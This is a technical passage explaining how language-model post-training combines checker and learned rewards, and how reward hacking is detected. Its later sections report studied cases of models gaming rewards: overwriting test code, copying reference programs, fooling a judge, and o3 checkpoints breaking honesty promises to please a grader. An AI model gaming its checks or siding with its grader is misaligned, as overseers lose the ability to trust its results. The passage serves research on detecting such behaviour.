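where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the advantage is about +0.69, so the student becomes more likely to write it. If the teacher's probability is 0.1 and the student's is 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39. A teacher trained on preferences and one trained against a checker both give feedback as log-probabilities, so the student never has to compare their original rewards. It also gets feedback on every token, even when a checker would have given all its responses the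 same score.

One of the three teachers had been trained on preferences, and another came from the end of the instruction and mixed-task stages. The math teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found that some training against checkers shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its math, so they used the older model to restore its math ability. In their math comparison, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0%, the teacher's level, within 30 steps. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps.

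Distillation also improved chat faster. From the same starting point, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on Arena Hard v2's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, compared with 80.7 after 160 steps of preference training. On creative writing, the two methods scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. But the step counts leave out the preference training that the preference teacher had already gone through. The comparison therefore supports using distillation to combine abilities that a developer has already trained, but does not show that distillation can create them with less training.

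### What developers leave out

A full test of routing would compare separate rewards with a single reward for everything, keeping the starting model, prompts and amount of training fixed. It would also vary the order and proportions one at a time. The published experiments test parts of this, usually on one company's models, and some of the most useful results are reported without figures. R1's last 400 steps and StepFun's split between 600 and 300 iterations are stronger evidence that these choices worked well enough to release than that they were the best available.

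Developers of the leading closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have not published comparable training recipes for their current models. Outsiders don't know which prompts get which reward, how many responses each reward scores or when preference training happens. They also don't know whether these companies train one policy on everything or merge specialists as DeepSeek now does.

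## Combining both scores for the same response

Routing gives each prompt one kind of reward, but many prompts suit both. A bug fix should pass its tests and be easy to read, and a factual answer should be true and well written. Developers can score the same response both ways and combine the results. The simplest rule adds the two scores. Other rules use the learned score to rank responses only within limits set by a checker, or only when the checker's verdicts meet some condition.

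### Adding checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, started with a preference reward model and added checks of correctness. Their system, RewardAgent, scores a response as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit the prompt. The researchers set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1.

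A language model called the router reads the prompt and chooses which checks to run. The factuality check finds the main factual difference between two responses, writes a query about it, gathers evidence from a search engine or the model's own knowledge, and scores each response against that evidence. This takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. The constraint check picks out requirements such as a word limit, writes a short Python test for each, and reports the share that the response passes. A component called the judger then adds up the scores.

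The preference reward model was ArmoRM, one of the nine that Frick and colleagues had compared. Peng and colleagues averaged accuracy over RM-Bench's chat pairs, JudgeBench's knowledge pairs and 444 new pairs in which one response breaks at least one constraint. ArmoRM alone scored 56.5%, and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 45.9% as a judge. RewardAgent, with GPT-4o-mini running the checks, scored 72.5%. When the researchers replaced both checks with a single score from GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs fell from 73.1% to 55.4%, so the gain came from the checking procedure rather than from adding a second model's score.

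The test pairs cover the two things the checks look for, so the average doesn't predict how well RewardAgent would do on ordinary requests. Choosing the right check can also be difficult. A version that used Llama-3-8B to choose checks and verify facts scored 52.9% on the JudgeBench pairs, but 73.1% when the researchers chose the checks instead.

With equal weights, the checks' influence depends on how much ArmoRM's scores for two responses usually differ. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, describes a linear layer that produces 19 scores and is fitted by regression on top of an existing preference reward model. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for inspecting reward models, a second network gives these scores weights that depend on the prompt and add up to one, and a further step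 corrects for bias. ArmoRM's page on Hugging Face lists correctness and truthfulness among the 19 qualities scored, so the preference score already contains some judgement of accuracy.

This design doesn't fix the range of the final score. If the preference scores of two responses typically differ by 0.05, the 0.5 penalty for breaking one constraint out of two outweighs the difference. If they typically differ by 3, the checks decide only close cases. The results suggest that the checks often outweighed the preference score. On RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%, so the checks must have reversed ArmoRM's choice on at least a quarter of the pairs. The factuality check may also have carried extra weight, because the paper describes its score as running from 0 to 1, but the model is prompted for a score from 1 to 10.

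Peng and colleagues then used RewardAgent to label pairs for DPO. To save money, they used the weaker Llama version, which had averaged 63.2% on the test pairs. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The responses came either from UltraFeedback or from Zephyr itself, which wrote eight for each of 20,000 prompts. In the table, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, CELLO tests complex instructions, and MT-Bench is a chat test scored out of 10.

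| Responses and labels | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 58.9 | 28.8 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 58.1 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 59.1 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Model's own, ArmoRM | 58.4 | 30.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
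| Model's own, RewardAgent | 59.5 | 31.3 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

Training on RewardAgent's labels gave better results than training on ArmoRM's on all seven tests when the labeled responses came from the model itself. With UltraFeedback's responses, it gave better results on four tests and worse results on three, including the chat test. The benefit of the checks was clearest on TriviaQA, where training on ArmoRM's labels lowered the score by 2 to 3 points and training on RewardAgent's left it about the same. The checks mainly prevented preference training from making the model less accurate. RewardAgent was also better than ArmoRM at choosing among 32 sampled answers.

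### Adding a preference score to a checker

*Tülu 3* tests the effect of adding a reward model's score to a checker's reward. Lambert and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with PPO, using either the checker's reward alone (10 or 0) or the sum of both scores. They repeated the comparison with six KL penalty strengths, from 0.1 down to 0.001. The checker's reward alone gave higher accuracy on GSM8K. Adding the reward model's score made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues report these results only in a plot, and they advise against adding the reward model's score.

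Peng and colleagues found that the combined score beat the preference score alone, while Lambert and colleagues found that it did worse than the checker alone. These findings are compatible because the baselines differ. Both would follow if the checks supplied most of the information about correctness. Peng and colleagues suggest using the matching check by itself on well-defined tasks.

GSM8K also gave the reward model little chance to improve accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already solved 84% of the test problems before its checker stage. If the model in this experiment was similar, most of its responses passed the checker, and the added score mainly favored some correct answers over others for their style, which doesn't raise accuracy.

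### Keeping the reward model within limits

A plain sum has another weakness, which is that a high enough score from the reward model can outweigh the checker's verdict. Tao and colleagues designed HERO to prevent this. HERO first splits the responses to a prompt into those that the checker accepts and those that it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set. If $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest scores in a response's own set, its reward is

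$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - m}{M - m} & \text{if the checker rejects } y, \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - m}{M - m} & \text{if the checker accepts } y. \end{cases}$$

The fraction is 0 for the lowest score in the set and 1 for the highest. Rejected responses therefore get rewards from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, and accepted ones from $1-\beta$ to $1+\beta$. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, every accepted response gets a higher reward than every rejected one.

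Suppose a policy writes four responses. The reward model scores the two wrong ones −2 and 5, and the two right ones 1 and 3. The table compares a plain sum with HERO when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. The advantages come from the GRPO formula.

| Response | Checker | Reward model | Plain sum | Advantage from sum | HERO reward | Advantage from HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.59 | −0.1 | −1.18 |
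| Wrong | 0 | 5 | 5 | +1.03 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.09 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 4 | +0.65 | 1.1 | +1.18 |

The plain sum ranks a wrong response first and makes one of the right responses slightly less likely. HERO makes both right responses more likely and both wrong ones less likely, with the reward model's scores adjusting how much each one changes. With the checker alone, the four advantages would be −1, −1, +1 and +1.

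Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, HERO's rescaling ignores how large the differences between scores were.

### What the limits do when every response fails

HERO also gives the policy something to learn when the checker rejects every response. All the rewards then lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, which suggests that the reward model has only a small influence. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If $f_i$ is the fraction in HERO's formula for response $i$, the advantage is

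$$A_i = \frac{2\alpha\,\big(f_i - \mathrm{mean}(f)\big)}{2\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(f)} = \frac{f_i - \mathrm{mean}(f)}{\mathrm{std}(f)}.$$

The range $\alpha$ cancels out when every response in a group gets the same verdict. Four wrong responses with scores of −2, 0, 3 and 5 get advantages of about −1.30, −0.56, +0.56 and +1.30, whether $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.01. GRPO would produce the same advantages from the reward model's raw scores. The limits therefore keep the reward model's scores from overriding the checker's verdicts when a group contains both right and wrong responses, but when all the verdicts agree, the reward model alone determines the update.

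That is risky if the reward model is unreliable on hard problems. Tao and colleagues tested how well their reward model ranked accepted responses above rejected ones in groups that contained both. The median AUROC was 0.92, so in a typical group an accepted response outscored a rejected one 92% of the time. In about 14% of groups, the ranking was close to random. The test couldn't cover groups in which every response failed, where the reward model has the most influence.

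When a language model was trained on the reward model's score alone, using problems with hard-to-check answers, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while its accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to below 20%. HERO's mixed groups should counteract this drift, since a wrong answer that exploits the reward model still scores lower than any right answer in the group.

HERO also gives each prompt a weight, which is meant to direct training towards difficult problems. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over prompts, the weight is

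$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}.$$

With $w_{\min} = 0.5$ and $w_{\max} = 2$, a prompt with an average spread of scores gets a weight $w$ of 1.25. HERO multiplies every reward for the prompt by $w$. But this has no effect under the standard GRPO formula, because $w$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, just as $\alpha$ does.

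Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that the weights raised average accuracy on easy-to-check tests from 60.8% to 62.0%. This may be because their code applies the weights to the advantages, since the paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", or because it leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The gain could also be chance. If the code leaves out the division, HERO's limits would also hold in all-wrong groups, and the reward model would have much less influence there than the calculation above implies.

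### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base briefly on 2,000 of its own correct answers, then trained it further in runs that each used 2,000 math problems. The learned score came from AceMath-7B-RM, and the rule-based checker was Math-Verify. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check ones, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

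| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

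HERO had the highest average in every comparison. It also did so on a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, OctoThinker, where it scored 40.1% on the easy-to-check tests after training on easy-to-check problems, compared with 38.1% for the reward model and 37.6% for the checker. (The paper's text gives 47.4% as the checker's average on hard-to-check tests, but in the table that figure belongs to the easy ones.)

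To find hard-to-check problems, the researchers generated solutions and kept problems whose solutions failed Math-Verify. Some of those solutions may have been wrong, so the distinction between "easy" and "hard" to check is unclear. A few scores may also contain errors, since the reward model's results on all four easy-to-check tests are identical in the second and third sets of runs.

A direct comparison supports the limits. Tao and colleagues tried weighted sums of the two scores, giving the checker 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. On the easy-to-check tests, the best sum reached 58.7%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone and 62.0% for HERO. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests, the best sum reached 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone and 73.2% for HERO. Adding the scores did little harm here, but it wasted the information in the reward model's scores.

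Most of HERO's gain on the easy-to-check tests came from ranking the wrong responses. When the reward model graded only wrong responses and every right response got the same reward, the average on those tests was 61.4%. Replacing HERO's reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one changed little, raising that average to 62.8% and lowering the HardVerify-Math score to 71.4%.

AceMath-7B-RM was trained on solutions to problems with checkable answers, so its score estimates correctness rather than human preference. HERO therefore combines two estimates of correctness, and its success is not evidence that adding a preference reward model to a checker would help in the same way.

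### Using step scores only when every response fails

HERO uses its reward model for every prompt, while *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses one only for prompts on which every response fails. Such prompts are common for small models. Before training, all of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's responses went unrewarded on 45.6% of MATH problems, and one pass of GRPO training lowered this only to 39.9%.

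VeriGate's learned score comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of the whole response. If the checker accepts at least one response and rejects at least one, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If it rejects all of them, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the response:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. It then subtracts the mean of all these sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage. When all the responses are right, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, as in GRPO.

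For example, a process reward model might score the three steps of one wrong response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for two good steps and a bad ending, and the three steps of another wrong response 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first response, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. Subtracting the mean of all six sums and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.97, +0.45 and −0.90 for the first response, and −0.06, −0.56 and −0.90 for the second. Training therefore makes the first response's two good steps more likely and its bad ending less likely, which a single score for the whole response could not do.

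If step scores are never negative, adding them up also gives a response with more steps larger sums at the start. When every step scores 0.5, for example, the first step has a sum of 2 in a four-step response but only 1 in a two-step response, although the process reward model rated every step equally. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the sums for a prompt by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. A habit that affects every response equally therefore doesn't distort the advantages, but one that appears in only some responses still can.

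The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on six math tests, calculated from the reported scores. Multiplying the step scores is a common way to combine them into one reward for the whole response.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Checker only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Checker only, Dr. GRPO (a revised GRPO) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, on every prompt | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all responses fail | 26.7 |
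| VeriGate's step sums, on every prompt | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate made the largest difference. Using the product of step scores on every prompt gave very poor results, but using it only when all responses failed beat GRPO with the checker alone. VeriGate's more elaborate step sums added about 1 point. Adding the checker's verdict to the step scores on every prompt gave no consistent benefit at any of the several weights tested.

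VeriGate beats ordinary GRPO by about 3 points and Dr. GRPO by only a little over 1. The improvements reported in the paper, about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, match the average of the relative gains on each test. This method counts a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME, one more problem out of 30, as a 50% gain. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by about 1.6 percentage points on average. One test set, AMC, accounts for more than two-thirds of the smaller model's total gain.

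Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, also combine step scores with a check of the final answer, but use both on every prompt. They trained models to answer questions with a search engine. A language model scores each search step from 0 to 1, and a program checks whether the final answer matches the reference. The reward for a step is

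$$\text{step score} + \text{outcome} - 1,$$

with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The steps of a failed search get between −1 and 0, and those of a successful search get between 0 and 1. A policy can't earn a positive reward for a search that looks thorough but leads to a wrong answer.

On three sets of questions, this rule gave a 3-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 49.1%. Adding all the step scores to the final reward gave 44.6%, and using the raw step scores without the subtraction gave 38.4%. Search-R1, a comparable system trained only on outcomes, averaged 42.9%. Simply adding scores can therefore work better than using a checker alone when the added score contains useful information, but here it gained only 1.7 points over Search-R1, compared with 6.2 for this rule.

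### Multiplying by resemblance to human work

The learned scores in HERO and VeriGate are meant to improve accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead use one for qualities that a checker ignores. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human-written responses from the policy's. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = c(x,y)\, D(x,y),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. Nobody has to compare responses, as they would for a preference reward model, but the method needs thousands of human examples.

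The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes. If a feature appears in a share $\rho$ of human responses and a share $\pi$ of the policy's, an ideal discriminator that uses only this feature gives responses containing it a score of $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$. In an experiment on writing stories, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of those from a policy trained without the discriminator. If the policy's share were 50%, an ominous story would score 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and any other story 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. Once the policy's share fell to 10%, both would score 0.5, and the discriminator would stop pushing the policy away from ominous stories. A fixed reward model that gave ominous stories lower scores would keep pushing until there were none.

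Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. The first was fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with the checker alone. But the policy trained with the checker alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

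For stories, a language model served as the checker by judging whether a story was better than a human one, so this experiment combined a preference with a measure of human style. A different judge preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training without the discriminator did slightly better on this measure but produced less varied stories. The discriminator read summaries of the stories because it relied heavily on length when given the full text, which made training unstable.

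The third task was arithmetic with a deliberately weak checker, which let the policy pass by editing the test file. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them included this cheat. With the checker alone, the policy learned to cheat almost every time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to about 60%. Cheating probably fell because the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the response.

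For bug fixing, adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them. Adding did worse on the arithmetic task because a cheating response kept the checker's full reward even when the discriminator gave it a low score. Multiplying the scores brought the total reward for such a response close to zero.

Multiplying the scores can penalize a correct response, which HERO's limits prevent. Suppose two responses are wrong and two are right, and the discriminator gives the right ones 0.9 and 0.1. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.66, −0.66, +1.72 and −0.40. Training makes the second correct response less likely because it doesn't look human. That is useful if the response passed by cheating, but harmful if it contains a sound but unusual solution.

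### Why the findings differ

The rules differ most when a prompt's responses all pass or all fail. The table shows which score determines the advantages under the standard GRPO formula.

| Rule | Some right, some wrong | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Both, and either can outweigh the other | Learned score | Learned score |
| HERO | Checker separates right from wrong, and the reward model ranks within each set | Reward model | Reward model |
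| VeriGate | Checker | Process reward model | None |
| VARL | Wrong responses get zero, and the discriminator ranks the right ones | None | Discriminator |

The benefit of a learned score depends on how often the model already succeeds. A small model often fails every attempt at a MATH problem, so a score that rates promising wrong answers above others gives it something to learn from. A model that already solves most of GSM8K rarely needs this, and the added score in *Tülu 3* mostly ranked GSM8K answers that were already correct.

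The learned score also has to contain information that the checker lacks and the final test measures. AceMath's reward model and the process reward models were built to judge reasoning, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on accuracy. Tülu 3's reward model had probably learned from general preferences, which contain little information about arithmetic. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model more directly. When they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference reward model, to score search steps, their 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 29.2% on seven sets of questions. It averaged 32.7% with outcome rewards alone and 37.5% with a model trained to judge search steps. The Skywork model was not designed to score single steps, so its low result may be due more to this mismatch than to a general weakness of preference rewards.

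Tests of accuracy can't detect better style, so a preference score judged only by them will look useless at best. On bug fixing, VARL would have seemed to add nothing to a checker if Damani and colleagues had measured only accuracy, but they also measured the size of the edits, which showed its advantage. None of these experiments uses a preference reward model within HERO's limits and measures both correctness and what people think of the answers, although those are the results a developer of a general assistant would most want.

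## Detecting reward hacking under each kind of reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the developer meant to reward. With a preference reward model, the policy usually drifts towards text that the reward model overrates, so quality rises for a while and then falls. With a checker, the policy more often finds one way to pass without doing the task and then uses it almost everywhere. The training reward goes up in both cases, so a developer needs a second measurement to detect the hacking.

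### Overoptimizing a preference reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take far more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

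The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. The gain starts to decline earlier when $\beta$ is larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak for each method. The best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$.

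If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 standard deviations above its starting value, when $d \approx 4.48$ (a KL divergence of about 20). The gain falls to 1.35 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 64 and to zero at about 148.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it also predicted results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

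One prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a confused answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't detect mistakes that both models make.

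Random noise in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero, a response with proxy score $s$ has an expected true score of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, the true gain is half the apparent gain, but it never turns into a loss. Like random checker errors, this noise only weakens the signal. The gold score can fall only if the proxy becomes less accurate on the kind of text that optimization produces. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

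DPO is also prone to reward hacking, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

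### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data delayed the decline, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, that the developer has $M$ comparisons, and that a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point can then gain at most

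$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and doubling a large number of normal draws raises the best one only slightly. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$. Under this rule, doubling the data allows about 0.7 more units of KL, and optimizing further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

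They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99), which grew by only 40% as the number of comparisons grew 500-fold. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

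### Hacking in R1's preference training

When DeepSeek trained R1 against its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose over roughly 700 steps while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The graph's axis for first-attempt success runs from 28% to 36%, so the loss was at most about 8 percentage points. DeepSeek attributed the decline to biases in the reward model and therefore kept R1's preference training short.

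The graph is good evidence that longer preference training can damage a model, but weaker evidence of hacking in the strict sense, because the reward model was never meant to score competitive programming. The policy may have become more helpful while losing some of its coding ability. Human ratings of the same responses would have distinguished this from hacking.

### What a checker leaves unchecked

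Developers often prefer checkers because they are harder to exploit, and it is tempting to conclude that a policy can't hack a verifiable reward at all. A program that compares two numbers does avoid one weakness of a reward model, since it has no learned weights that become unreliable on unfamiliar text. But it still rewards only what it checks. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

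$$\text{average reward} - \text{true success rate} = P(\text{wrong but accepted}) - P(\text{right but rejected}).$$

A policy can raise its reward by increasing the first probability on the right, and nothing in the training objective discourages this.

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which this happened without encouragement. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems, in an environment where a submitted program could interfere with the code that tested it. The prompt named the testing function but did not mention the flaw. Before training, the model tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of responses. In every training run, the model discovered it within about 80 to 100 steps.

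By the end of training, the model cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems, passing only a test it had written. In another 14%, its answer was correct but it still tried to replace the test. It therefore solved at most 21% of the problems. The same model trained without the flaw cheated on almost none. In some runs, correct answers became rarer late in training because a response no longer had to be correct to earn the reward.

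GRPO gives a passing response a larger advantage when few others in its group pass, so it can quickly strengthen an exploit when a task is too hard for the policy. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports this problem with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model often returned a thinly disguised copy of the reference program, and those responses were probably the only ones to earn a reward. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model cheated less crudely, rewriting the easy operations but not the slow one that was worth speeding up.

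Reward hacking learned on one task can spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward alongside the reward used in training, then tested the trained models on two other sets of programming problems. The models also cheated on these, though less often on the more difficult set, where cheating was also harder.

Checks on instructions have a different weakness, since a response can meet a constraint and still be nonsense. Lambert and colleagues found that Tülu 3's training could overoptimize such constraints. For half of the prompts in that stage, the reward depended only on the constraint, so only the KL penalty discouraged low quality in the rest of the response.

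A model-based verifier has both weaknesses, because it is a learned model and may also check too little. One example was the policy that earned rewards from a verifier by answering with a single bracket. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found another in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, while training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge could see the correct answer to each problem, but the policy still learned to fool it, and true accuracy collapsed.

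### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model looks the same as one that does what its developers want, so comparing the reward with a more accurate check doesn't reveal the difference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

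Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The difference in their behaviour shows how much the model's belief about the grader matters. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a strange preference stated in the prompt, or recognise it as a test.

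The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, and the choice was often explicit in its reasoning.

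To test whether later checkpoints were simply more easily influenced by the documents, Højmark and colleagues also set the coding-style preferences of other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader increased on average during training, while the results for the other pairs changed little. The increase therefore seems specific to graders, although its size varied between evaluations and all the checkpoints came from one run.

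Training on exploits strengthens a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. A developer who rewards cheating on programming tests may therefore get a model that also follows its grader elsewhere. The o3 results come from a version that was trained further before release.

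### Catching it during training

Before training starts, the developer should set aside a stronger check than the training reward, along with prompts that the policy never trains on. For code, the check can be a larger set of tests that runs where the submitted program can't reach it. For a model-based verifier, it can be a much stronger model from another family, with people checking some of its verdicts. For a preference reward model, the best choice is human ratings, supplemented by tasks with known answers. A second reward model fitted to the same data is a poor choice because it probably shares the first one's errors.

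The developer scores the same responses at regular intervals with both the training reward and the stronger check, and plots the two together. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, Verma advises looking first at the separate components of the reward and at what the policy is doing.

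| Training reward | Stronger check | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The policy is improving | Continue |
| Rises | Stays level | The extra reward comes from something unimportant, or the check is too easy | Read samples and add harder prompts |
| Rises | Falls | Overoptimization or an exploit | Go back to the best checkpoint and repair the reward |
| Jumps suddenly | Not yet measured | The policy may have found an exploit | Run the check at once and read newly rewarded responses |
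| Level | Level, but responses become much shorter | The policy may be skipping its reasoning | Decide whether the reasoning matters |

The stronger check needs enough prompts to show a real change. If accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 prompts and 4 points with 500. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the number of samples increased from 36 to 500.

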